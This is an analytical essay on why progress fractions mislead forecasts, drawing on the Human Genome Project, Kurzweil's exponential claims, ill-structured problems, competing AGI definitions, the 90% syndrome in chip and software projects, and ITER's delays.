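The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA by 2005. The project is a good test of linear and logarithmic readings of progress because a letter of DNA is a clear unit and several people published counts along the way.

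In late 1996, *Ramping Up for Production Sequencing*, an article in the project's newsletter, reported that close to 1% had been sequenced. A year later JASON (1997), a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported about 80 million letters, or 2.7%. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American side of the project, gave about 6% in its sequencing goals for October 1998 (NHGRI 1998). Strategic Genomics' *Methods*, the notes to an independent running count, gives 571 million letters, or 19%, for March 2000. Walgate, in *Public or private*, reported that 24% had reached the final standard of accuracy by 26 June 2000, when the project announced its first draft.

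| Date | Share finished | Years left at the average rate since 1990 | Years left if the total doubles every year | Actual years to completion in April 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | 1% | 600 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| November 1997 | 2.7% | 257 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| October 1998 | 6% | 125 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| March 2000 | 19% | 40 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| June 2000 | 24% | 31 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

In October 1998, eight years into the Human Genome Project, linear extrapolation implied another 125 years of work. The planners moved the completion date up from 2005 to the end of 2003, which NHGRI called "highly ambitious, even audacious", given how little was finished. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the project announced completion on 14 April 2003. It had cost $2.7 billion, less than the original estimate of $3 billion.

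Part of the error in the linear projection comes from averaging over years when the project had hardly begun sequencing. By October 1998, laboratories could produce about 90 million letters a year, and at that rate the rest would have taken 31 years. That estimate is still seven times too long, because output kept rising.

The counts are less exact than the table suggests. *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues) found 227 million finished letters in public databases around the turn of 1999, or 7.6% of the genome. *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* (Russo) reports that Robert Waterston, who directed one of the large sequencing centres, later said the project had done a disappointing 10% as of 1998. Linear extrapolation from any of these figures gives a completion date far from 2003.

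### What the early years had built

The share of letters sequenced left out most of what the project did before 1996. According to its newsletter, the work until then had gone into maps of the genome, software and automated equipment that would make large-scale sequencing affordable. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos list the results in *The Human Genome Project*. By September 1994, researchers had a genetic map with 3,000 markers, at least twice their goal. By October 1998, they had placed 52,000 reference points on the physical map, against a goal of 30,000. They had also practised on smaller genomes, including those of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*.

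An indicator that omits part of the work usually makes a project look closer to completion than it is. Here the indicator omitted work that was already done, so the project looked further from completion than it was.

The increase in output still required a risky decision. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, proposed at a meeting in Houston in February 1999 that the centres finish a working draft by spring 2000, eighteen months sooner than planned. Collins and colleagues recall that less than 15% of the genome had been sequenced by then, but that the necessary automation, software and instruments existed in basic form. Earlier attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and this plan needed a tenfold increase within months. The new sequencing machines performed poorly at first, but by January 2000 the twenty centres together were reading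 1,000 letters a second, compared with about 1,000 a day at the best laboratory of the mid-1980s.

Competition probably helped. Waterston attributed the acceleration to improved machines and to the announcement by Celera, a private company, that it would also sequence the human genome. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reports that some researchers also saw the race as a reason for the new draft deadline, which leaders had brought forward twice in six months. Celera did not exist until May 1998, so a trend line drawn in 1997 could not have included it.

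### Kurzweil's seven doublings

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil often uses the genome project to argue that people underestimate exponential growth. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) quotes him as saying that the project had finished only 1% after seven of its fifteen years, and that critics called the goal impossible. Kurzweil counters that 1% doubled every year for seven years is 100%, and concludes, "It was right on schedule."

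Kurzweil's figures for the Human Genome Project vary between talks. In one, he said it was 2% complete after ten years (Kurzweil 2006), and in another, 1% after seven and a half (Kurzweil 2007). The official count was close to 1% after six years and 2.7% after seven. The 2006 figure is far too low, since the project had already finished 24% and drafted much more before its tenth anniversary.

Despite these errors, the arithmetic is surprisingly accurate. The finished share rose from about 1% in late 1996 to over 90% in April 2003, which is about six and a half doublings in just under six and a half years. The table's yearly-doubling column is never off by more than about nine months.

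The doublings averaged one a year, but each took between eight and ten months until the middle of 2000, and about seventeen months after that. NHGRI had explained in 1998 that the end would be harder because machines could produce a rough sequence quickly, while filling the gaps and resolving discrepancies took more labour. An analyst could calculate the one-year average only after both the fast and slow periods had happened. JASON reported that half of the sequence available in November 1997 had appeared in the previous six months. Anyone who projected that pace would have expected a finished genome in mid-2000, almost three years too early.

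Kurzweil's account of the experts is also incomplete. He told his audience that even scientists get stuck in an "intuitive linear view" of change. JASON's scientists were worried about the schedule, but they calculated the growth rate needed to meet the 2005 deadline instead of dividing seven years by 2.7%. They found that capacity would have to double every eighteen months for seven years, and reported that most observers thought this would take significant advances in technology. Those advances came, and the project finished before the deadline.

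### The last 8%

The finished sequence of 2003 covered 2.86 billion of the genome's estimated 3.1 billion letters, or 92.3%, according to Strategic Genomics in *How much of the human genome has been sequenced*. NHGRI's 1998 goals did not require the rest. In a note, NHGRI defined the finished sequence as the part of human DNA that existing technology could copy and read reliably, and warned that the centromeres, the highly repetitive regions in the middle of chromosomes, might not be ready by 2003.

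If we nevertheless take the whole genome as the end point, both forecasts were far too short. In April 2003, linear progress implied about thirteen more months of work, and yearly doubling implied about six weeks. Researchers published the complete sequence in March 2022, almost nineteen years later.

The remaining letters counted the same as the others but were much harder to read. The machines of the 1990s read fragments of up to about 800 letters, and software pieced these together by their overlaps. The geneticist Evan Eichler, quoted in MacBride (2022), compared the task to a jigsaw puzzle in which many of the tiny pieces look alike. He and his colleagues needed three sequencing methods and new computational tools to place those pieces. The count of letters was exact, but equal numbers of letters took unequal amounts of work. A forecaster who wants to know the time left needs a scale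 on which equal steps take equal work.

### When a logarithmic reading is justified

A forecaster has good grounds for a logarithmic reading when the quantity is measured on a scale with a true zero, the target is a known value on that scale, and a known cause of growth should last until the target is reached. The savings account meets these conditions, because the bank pays interest on the balance. The genome project met them well enough for the part it set out to finish. Its planners could count letters, knew roughly how many there were, and could see why output was rising. A finished letter cost about 50 cents in 1998 and about 9 cents by November 2002.

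Analysts can measure the computing that goes into an AI training run and explain why it grows, but nobody knows how much human-level AI requires. Suppose the largest run has grown from 10²⁰ operations to 10²³. On a logarithmic scale, that is half of the way to a target of 10²⁶, but only 15% of the way to a target of 10⁴⁰. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they put coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, on a logarithmic scale.

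Kurzweil's use of the genome story in 2007 has problems beyond its target. O'Keefe reports that Kurzweil believed humanity was near the "1% moment" in technological growth and expected computers to surpass human intelligence by 2027. "Technological growth" has no unit and no defined 100%. Even if it did, seven yearly doublings from 2007 would have ended in 2014, so his date must rest on something else. It may still turn out to be close, but the genome project doesn't support it.

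Hindsight makes it easy to find a logarithmic reading that fits. Kurzweil says that scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome when the Human Genome Project began in 1990. Doubling every year from there reaches 100% in 13.3 years, in 2003, when the project was declared complete. But this result depends on a doubling time that nobody had established in 1990. Doubling every ten months would give 2001, and doubling every eighteen months would give 2010.

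Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete* describes a bet that Trey Ideker and Jared Roach made in 1998 on how many letters the public databases would hold at the end of 2005, counting only sequence with no more than one error in 10,000. Neither would pay if the total was between 2.6 and 2.8 billion, or about 90% of the genome as they then estimated it. Ideker would pay $1 if it was lower, and Roach would pay $3 if it was higher. Extrapolating linearly from the 6% finished by October 1998 would have given about 11% by the end of 2005. The final count was around 2.86 billion, and Roach paid the $3.

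## When the end point is loosely defined

Ideker and Roach could settle their bet about the genome because they had agreed in 1998 on what to count, how accurate it had to be and when to count it. People who say a technology is a third of the way to a milestone have seldom agreed on anything so exact. A progress-fraction argument needs a fixed end point, but many are vague, ambiguous or incompletely known.

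A vague end point has borderline cases. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) collects four prominent definitions of AGI (artificial general intelligence), including OpenAI's, which is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean 51% of the work or 90%. Suppose AI went from doing none of this work to doing 30% of it in ten years. It would be 59% of the way to the lower threshold, with seven years left at the same rate, but only a third of the way to the higher one, with twenty years left.

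An end point is ambiguous when one name covers several conditions. "The complete human genome" had one fairly exact meaning in 2003 and another in 2022. The average of those dates, about 2012, is not the completion date under either meaning.

When an end point is incompletely known, people can agree on how to describe it without knowing everything that reaching it will require. For example, a car that drives anywhere as safely as a careful person is a clear enough goal, but nobody could have listed in advance every situation the car would have to handle.

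A forecaster can deal with vagueness by setting a threshold, and with ambiguity by choosing a definition. Neither helps with unknown requirements, which people discover mainly by working toward the milestone.

### Requirements that appear during the work

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six marks of a well structured problem. The problem has a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the start, the goal and every state in between. The solver can also represent the moves between states, and any knowledge picked up along the way. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's model of how it behaves is completely accurate. All this takes a practical amount of computation and search.

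A progress fraction requires at least the test for reaching the end point, C, and the states in between. Without them, C is undefined and we can't say where B lies.

Simon's main example of an ill structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a number of rooms and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 to get a more believable figure. Most other requirements come up later. For example, the requirement that the house stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside doesn't matter until the architect turns to the heating. A late requirement can also undo an earlier solution, and some requirements may never come to mind.

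At any moment, the architect is working on a fairly well structured problem, such as choosing a boiler, but the design as a whole lacks structure. A manager could therefore correctly report that the heating plans are 80% complete and still have no sound figure for the house. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments each had a clear task, but near the end they generally found that their requirements overlapped and that they had to compromise.

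Simon argued that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that existing AI methods could handle both. Reed's *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (2016) broadly supports him after forty years of further research. It also notes that in design problems the initial, intermediate and goal states (A, B and C in the progress formula) are all incompletely specified.

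In the same year as Simon's paper, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked problems" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, using examples from public policy such as poverty and street crime. A wicked problem has no stopping rule. A chess game ends under the rules, and an architect's project ends when the client moves in, but a planner who works on poverty stops because the money, time or patience has run out. If a city has spent 60% of its anti-poverty budget, there is still no equivalent fraction for its progress on poverty.

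### Why progress can enlarge the task

The software engineer Steve Newman applied a similar idea to AI in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023). He argued that in some problems, people cannot see the later difficulties until they have solved the earlier ones. Progress then raises their estimate of the size of the whole task.

Newman's clearest case is the self-driving car. In 2007, driverless cars performed well in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and a multi-billion-dollar race to develop them followed. Engineers cannot learn how a car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it cannot drive enough miles to encounter many fire crews until it can handle rubbish. By 2023, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, and their developers were still finding new problems. People had begun putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to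 disrupt them, and one car had driven into wet concrete.

He expected the same of AGI. Before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said that a top mark in an advanced school biology exam required substantial reasoning. When GPT-4 got one, Newman concluded that vast knowledge and shallow reasoning were enough, so a top mark was a smaller step towards AGI than people had thought. In *AI is Racing Forward* (2024), he added that evaluators overlook tasks that AI systems cannot yet attempt, such as managing a class of eight-year-olds or finding out why a team is underperforming.

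A reader objected in the comments that many of these tasks need access more than intelligence. An AI with a team's emails and chat history might diagnose the team's problems quite well. This matters for a forecast because a company can grant access in an afternoon, while developing a missing ability may take years of research. A long list of untried tasks therefore doesn't necessarily mean a long wait.

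Newman's argument also depends on how long the discoveries continue. The list of road hazards was long but finite, and Waymo has since opened driverless taxi services in several American cities. That completes the milestone if "self-driving" meant a taxi in a mapped city, but not if it meant a car that can go anywhere.

### A task list that grows

A small model shows what such discoveries do to a progress fraction. A project starts with 100 known tasks. Its staff finish 10 a year and discover 8 new ones a year. After n years they have finished 10n tasks out of 100 + 8n known ones, so the progress fraction is

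f = 10n / (100 + 8n)

With this value of f and t = n, the formula t(1 − f)/f gives an estimate of 10 − 0.2n years left. But the list of unfinished tasks shrinks by only 2 a year, so the project takes 50 years in total, and 50 − n are left.

| Year | Known tasks | Finished | Progress fraction | Projected years left | Projected finish | Actual years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 10 | 9% | 9.8 | Year 10.8 | 49 |
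| 5 | 140 | 50 | 36% | 9 | Year 14 | 45 |
| 10 | 180 | 100 | 56% | 8 | Year 18 | 40 |
| 20 | 260 | 200 | 77% | 6 | Year 26 | 30 |
| 30 | 340 | 300 | 88% | 4 | Year 34 | 20 |
| 40 | 420 | 400 | 95% | 2 | Year 42 | 10 |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | 100% | 0 | Year 50 | 0 |

The fraction rises every year, so each annual report contains good news. But the projected finish date moves almost ten months later each year, and the projected time left is always exactly a fifth of the actual time left. In year 10, the staff have finished everything on the original list and report that the project is 56% complete, although they have done only 20% of the work it will turn out to need.

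A better estimate of the time left is K/(r − d), where K is the number of unfinished tasks, r is the number finished each year, and d is the number of new tasks discovered each year. This estimate is very sensitive to d. If 100 tasks remain and 10 are finished each year, the project will take another 20 years with 5 discoveries a year, and another 100 years with 9. With 10 discoveries a year, the project never ends, but the fraction of tasks completed still climbs toward 100% because the 100 unfinished tasks become a smaller part of a growing total.

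The model rests on the strong assumption that discoveries never slow down. If the staff found 8 new tasks in the first year, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and so on, they would find only about 16 in all. The project would take less than twelve years, so the original ten-year estimate would have been quite good.

The effect of working faster also depends on what causes the discoveries. If new tasks appear at a fixed yearly rate, doubling the staff's speed to 20 tasks a year cuts the project from 50 years to about 8. On Newman's account, each finished task reveals an average of 0.8 new ones. The total is then 500 tasks at any speed, so doubling the speed only halves the time, to 25 years. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development needs to know which of these is closer to the truth.

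A manager can use the project's own records to estimate the time left. In year 10, they show that the unfinished list has shrunk from 100 tasks to 80. At that pace, the rest will take 40 years, which is correct. The progress fraction hides this figure because it combines the finished work with the growth of the list.

### The first-step fallacy

Newman treats early successes as real steps toward the goal, but there is an older objection to that assumption. In the 1950s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation. Researchers in the field solved many problems within a year and felt that a working system was close. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bar-Hillel's explanation that they had solved the simplest problems, and that the "few" remaining ones were "very hard indeed". Over ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million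 on the research without getting high-quality automatic translation.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw the same pattern across AI. When two researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", he replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits Bar-Hillel with naming this reasoning the "first-step fallacy".

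1. A program performs a task for which people need intelligence.
2. The task lies on a continuous path to the full range of human abilities.
3. The program has therefore covered part of the distance.
4. More work of the same kind will cover the rest at a similar rate.

Dreyfus granted that programs had early successes, including a draughts program that beat a former Connecticut champion. Bar-Hillel's complaint was about the rate of progress. If researchers solve the easy problems first, their early speed is a poor guide to their later speed, even when the path is continuous.

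Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not reproduce some forms of human thought, however much researchers improved their programs. He pointed out that a chess player first notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through the moves. Programs could only work through moves, and the number of possible sequences grew exponentially.

He made two claims of very different strength. The first, that early success does not prove that a continuous path exists, is logically sound. The second was that no such path existed for digital computers, and to establish it he needed to show that nothing a computer does could take the place of noticing the rook.

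The record since 1965 is the best evidence against that stronger claim. Dreyfus made fun of Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through far more moves. Simon had also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem. In September 2026, according to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Dreyfus also argued that a computer could not move a robot arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and Papert (1968) mocked him for it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Robots have since played the game against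 people.

More recent doubts have also become outdated quickly. In 2021, Mitchell described the transfer of learning to new situations as an unsolved problem. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Such results are hard to reconcile with a barrier between narrow tasks and general ability, especially as similar training methods now produce systems that translate, write programs and prove theorems.

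The critics were more accurate about dates. Simon predicted that chess would take ten years, but it took forty, so early success was a poor basis for a forecast even when there was a path to the goal. Dreyfus also expected further advances to need a machine more like the brain. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, which he thought inadequate, but they learn from data rather than relying on the hand-written rules he criticised.

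Common sense, which Dreyfus considered the recurring obstacle, is still uneven in AI systems. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

### Moved goalposts and clarified ones

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a habit of saying, whenever AI does something new, that it was never the real test. Chess mattered less to discussions of intelligence after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, by convincing judges in text conversations that it was human, the result barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" to exclude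 machines. Newman gives a more charitable explanation, that people find out a goal was incomplete only by reaching it.

Adding a requirement to a milestone sometimes clarifies the end point and sometimes moves it. To tell which has happened, it can help to consider whether the people who first named the milestone would have accepted the requirement at the time, which would make it a clarification. If they would not have, the end point has moved, and any earlier progress fraction was measured against a different milestone.

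Nobody in 2007 would have called it unfair to require that a self-driving car not drive into wet concrete, even though nobody had written that requirement down.

Chess is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the field that says early researchers believed understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. They might have been surprised that a machine could become chess champion and do nothing else. But in 1957 Simon had also predicted machines that could handle the whole range of problems people apply their minds to. That was the end point, and chess was an indicator of it. Researchers who stopped using chess after 1997 dropped a bad indicator without changing the end point.

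Another requirement, that an AGI make revolutionary scientific discoveries, doesn't fit the term's original purpose. Shane Legg and the other researchers who settled on the term in the early 2000s wanted a name for machines with general abilities. Most people have such abilities but never make a revolutionary discovery.

A loosely defined end point can also be moved closer. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that artificial general intelligence (AGI) once covered any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, many in the field narrowed the term to tasks done at a computer, and later to economically valuable computer tasks. Each change raises the progress fraction without any improvement in the technology. A construction project can similarly improve its record by dropping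 a milestone, as the fusion project ITER has done. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has accepted that people are watering down the definition of AGI, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* (2026).

The test is limited because it depends on what people would have said, and the founders of a field may have disagreed or never considered the matter. It works best when they left a written definition.

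### Rival verdicts on whether AGI exists

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither of them specified a definition or a test. Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved.

People disagreed just as widely earlier in the year, when the models were weaker. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. Leading models met the first two, and the researchers did not require the third, since few humans meet it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about their article,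 objects that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

Todd concluded that models of about the same generation were not AGI under any of his four definitions. He agreed that they were expert-level at questions with known answers, but said they were worse than almost all humans at managing a project that takes more than a few days and at learning from long experience. The two sides mostly agreed about what the models could do, but differed on whether weaknesses that hardly any person has should disqualify a machine from being AGI.

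| Standard | System | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate conversation and expert problem solving | Leading models, early 2026 | Met, according to Chen and co-authors |
| Median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks (Google DeepMind) | Leading models, early 2026 | Not met, according to Todd |
| Reasoning and combining knowledge | AI in September 2026 | Met, according to The Hornet |
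| Acting in the world to produce outcomes | AI in September 2026 | A long way to go, according to The Hornet |
| An eight-hour task, with success at least half the time | GPT-6 Astra | Met, on Huxiu's figures |
| An eight-hour task, with success at least 80% of the time | GPT-6 Astra | Not met, on Huxiu's figures |

The last two rows differ only in the required success rate. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours if half its attempts have to succeed, but for only 70 minutes if 80% have to.

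Huxiu also argues that the disagreement itself shows that AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would end the dispute. But people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the term has several definitions.

Even OpenAI's executives gave different answers about progress toward AGI. Huxiu reports that one expected it by the end of the year, another put progress at 80%, and Brockman called AGI more of a spiritual concept. The 80% figure lacks a starting point as well as an end point. It implies AGI in 2029 if counted from OpenAI's founding in December 2015, or in 2044 if counted from the 1956 conference that launched AI research.

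### What a definition has to fix

Before anyone can give a progress fraction for AGI, a definition has to settle at least five matters.

A definition of the end point must name the tasks a system has to perform. The phrase "a wide range of tasks" leaves open whether physical work counts, and whether a system may fail at some tasks if it excels at others. One proposed definition lists ten cognitive abilities and averages the scores, which requires deciding how much each ability should count.

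The definition of the end point must also set a standard of success, including whom the system has to match and how often it has to succeed. Beating a randomly chosen person at tax law is easy and of little interest, since companies hire specialists. Todd therefore prefers a comparison with skilled people.

Whether a system has reached the end point can also depend on cost. In 2025, according to Science News, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode on an earlier version of the ARC test, and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A system that can do a job, but at a hundred times a worker's wage, meets a definition that ignores cost but hardly meets one based on replacing workers.

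A definition should also specify how autonomous the system must be, including what help people may give it and what software may surround it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points because the surrounding software was different.

Finally, someone has to judge whether a loosely defined milestone has been reached. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the answer. Scientific American pointed out that the agreement left open how the panel would decide. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 the companies had replaced the AGI condition in their contract with a fixed term.

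## Work that counts as done but is not

A company developing a computer chip has a much clearer end point than one developing AGI. Its engineers work to a specification and a schedule, and tests will show whether the chip works. Their progress estimates can still be far too high, because a task counted as finished may contain a fault that nobody has found.

### The 90% syndrome

When work is counted as done but is not, the usual result is what project managers call the 90% syndrome. A project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe it as common in software, construction, consumer electronics and semiconductors. They studied two projects, which they call Rattlesnake and Python, at a leading semiconductor firm.

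The Rattlesnake plan allowed 34 weeks for the chip to pass once through design, layout, prototype, testing and production. At the week-34 deadline, the project was apparently 79% complete. Applying the progress formula to that figure gives nine more weeks of work. But tests of the prototype had revealed major problems, so the engineers had to revise the design, and tests of the second prototype revealed more. The project finished 47 weeks late, in week 81.

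Python was 73% complete at its deadline in week 39, which implies another 14 weeks at its average pace until then. It took another 30 weeks because progress had slowed from 1.8 percentage points a week to 0.9.

### The rework cycle

An ordinary schedule lists each task as either to do or done. The consultant Kenneth Cooper argued that this leaves out most of what goes wrong. *The Rework Cycle* (Cooper, 1993) defines the "quality" of work as the share that will never need redoing. The rest becomes undiscovered rework, which counts as finished although someone will have to do it again. Once a test or a later stage exposes the fault, the task becomes known rework. Staff then redo it, and may get it wrong again.

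Ford and Sterman model the cycle in more detail. A circuit in a chip design might go through it as follows.

1. A designer completes the circuit and sends it for checking.
2. A checker approves it, either because it is right or because the check misses a fault.
3. Managers release it to the next team as part of a package. In chip design the package is nearly the whole design, because the next team needs almost all of it to make the masks for printing the chip.
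4. Other teams lay out the chip, make the masks and build a prototype.
5. A test engineer finds a short circuit and traces it to the design. The two teams agree on what has to change.
6. The designer corrects the circuit, which then goes through checking, release, layout, masks, fabrication and testing again.

Between steps 2 and 5, the faulty circuit counts as done, and so does everything other teams have built on it. If someone discovers the fault late, each of those teams may have to redo its work.

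Cooper estimated quality for dozens of projects and found values from 0.9 down to below 0.1. At 0.2, a team does the work five times on average. Commercial software needed at most one and a half full rounds of rework, while advanced military aerospace projects needed at least four. Larger technological leaps meant more rework. Cooper acknowledges that the sample over-represents troubled projects, since managers seldom hire consultants for projects that are going well. Faults typically took between a quarter and three-quarters of the scheduled design time to be discovered.

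### How 70% can look like 91%

Suppose a team has ten months to produce 1,000 drawings and works at exactly the planned speed of 100 a month. Seven drawings in ten are right. The other three have faults that come to light seven months later, and the team then redoes those drawings with the same success rate. The project is good enough to deliver when 95% of the drawings are right. (Some faults always escape. In Ford and Sterman's main simulation, errors amounting to 5% of the project reach the customer.)

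| End of month | Reported as done | Actually right | Months left, from the reported fraction | Actual months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 35% | 5.0 | 18 |
| 7 | 70% | 49% | 3.0 | 16 |
| 10 | 91% | 70% | 1.0 | 13 |
| 11 | 97% | 76% | 0.3 | 12 |
| 14 | 97% | 83% | 0.4 | 9 |
| 17 | 97% | 89% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 23 | 99% | 95% | 0.2 | 0 |

For the first seven months, reported progress is exactly on schedule because the team has not found any faults yet. At the ten-month deadline, the team reports 910 drawings done, but 210 of those are faulty. Reported progress stays at 97% from month 11 to month 17 because each month the team redoes 30 faulty drawings and finds 30 more.

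One of Cooper's clients had a similar experience on a project with 1,000 staff and called it the "Lost Year". The project seemed about 70% complete at both the start and the end of the year. According to Cooper, real completion had risen from about 30% to 60%, while the staff found and corrected a great deal of faulty work that they had already counted as done. For a project that reports 90%, Cooper suggests a true figure of 75 or 80% in the article, and possibly only 70% in the abstract.

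In the example, even a manager who knew the true fraction would make a poor forecast. After ten months, 70% of the drawings are right. At that rate, the team would reach 95% in less than four more months, but it takes thirteen. The team could redo 100 drawings a month, but after month 11 it never knows of more than about 30 that need it, so hiring more people would not help. Ford and Sterman's simulation likewise reproduced Python's stall even with more than enough staff.

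Finding faults after three months instead of seven lets the team deliver in month 16, seven months earlier. Both versions of the project have 700 correct drawings in month 10, but the one that can finish sooner reports less progress at the deadline, only 79%.

### Underestimated size and poor visibility

In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (1988), the computer scientist Tarek Abdel-Hamid simulated a NASA software project and traced the syndrome to two causes that act together. Managers underestimate the work, and they cannot measure progress precisely because so little of it is visible.

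The two causes can combine. Suppose a team budgets 1,000 hours for a program that will take 2,000. Since nobody can see how much of an unfinished program works, the team reports the share of budgeted hours it has used as its progress. After 900 hours it reports that the program is 90% complete and on schedule, although it has done only 45% of the work. Either cause alone would do less harm, since a team that could see its true progress would notice the wrong budget early.

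In an earlier version of their paper, Ford and Sterman (1999) object that projects with a clear and stable scope also stall, so the stalling cannot be explained only by tasks that were underestimated or grew during the work. They suggest another cause, the practice of overlapping stages to save time. A team that starts before an earlier one has finished relies more on work that nobody has fully tested. In Ford and Sterman's 2003 simulations, increasing overlap by 50% shortened the project by 22% but raised the errors that reached the customer from 5% of the project to 6.7%. A further 50% increase in overlap shortened the project by only another 6%.

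### Why people hide faults

Engineers also conceal faults they have found. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) takes its title from the nickname of a weekly meeting at a large defence contractor. Every team leader there was behind schedule and said nothing, hoping that another team would have to admit it first. The deadline would then move for everyone, and the silent teams could catch up without being blamed.

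A team that exposes another team's fault gets the extra time too, but it can expect retaliation. Engineers see one another every day and will probably work together on the next project, so silence is usually safer. But silence harms the project, because teams can recognise and solve some problems only by sharing what they know. Ford and Sterman report that the electrical systems in one carmaker's new model together needed twice as much power as the alternator could supply.

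Ford and Sterman simulated the Python project twice, once with no concealment and once with the teams before the final test stage hiding every fault they found. With full concealment, the project seemed to progress faster for most of the planned 39 weeks. Testing then exposed so many hidden faults that apparent completion fell for ten weeks. The project finished 15 weeks later than without concealment, and total work was 200% of the original scope instead of 134%. These results come from a model fitted to the real project. To get that fit, the researchers had to assume that staff concealed half of the faults they found, and their fieldwork suggests that the real share is often higher.

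### ITER

ITER is an international experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its 2016 plan scheduled First Plasma, a brief test in which the machine would hold hot, electrically charged gas for the first time, for 2025.

In December 2017, ITER's *Halfway to First Plasma* announced that 50% of the work up to First Plasma was complete. The project had assigned 24% of the total to design, 48% to buildings and manufacturing, and 20% to assembly and installation. Design was nearly 95% complete, and buildings and manufacturing were about 53% complete. Together they account for 48 of the 50 percentage points, so hardly any of the progress was in assembly, when parts from different factories have to fit together.

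By the end of 2021 the figure was 75.8%, according to ITER's *Corporate Highlights*. A straight line through the two percentages reaches 100% in about October 2025, in time for the planned First Plasma. But management later said it had been clear since October 2020 that the project could not meet the 2025 date. The 2021 report warned that some parts on the critical path would arrive late, but a percentage of all the work does not give those parts extra weight.

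The same report said that many of the risks of building these parts for the first time were now closed, partly because South Korea had delivered two of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber that will contain the plasma. Both sectors turned out to be faulty. According to ITER's *Annual Report 2022*, welding at the factory had distorted them and a third sector, so automated equipment could not reliably weld them to their neighbours. Cooling pipes on the thermal shield had also started to crack because of chlorine residues near the welds.

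In May 2022, before ITER announced these faults, cranes lowered the first assembled section of the vessel into place, and measurements confirmed that it was in the correct position. In November the project halted assembly of the vessel. Workers would have to remove the section and take it apart. The repairs lasted until the summer of 2026, according to ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026), and involved removing about 11 kilometres of pipe.

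A new plan in 2024 dropped the old First Plasma milestone, a test scheduled for 2025, and set the start of research operations for 2034. In a press summary, ITER (2024) blamed the delay on the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts for the first time, quality problems, and overly optimistic planning. It dropped the milestone for a separate reason, which was that the test would have had little scientific value because important components would not have been ready. Now that the delay gave the project time to install them, ITER said, keeping the early test would be "illogical". Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* quotes the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, calling the old milestone "rather symbolic".

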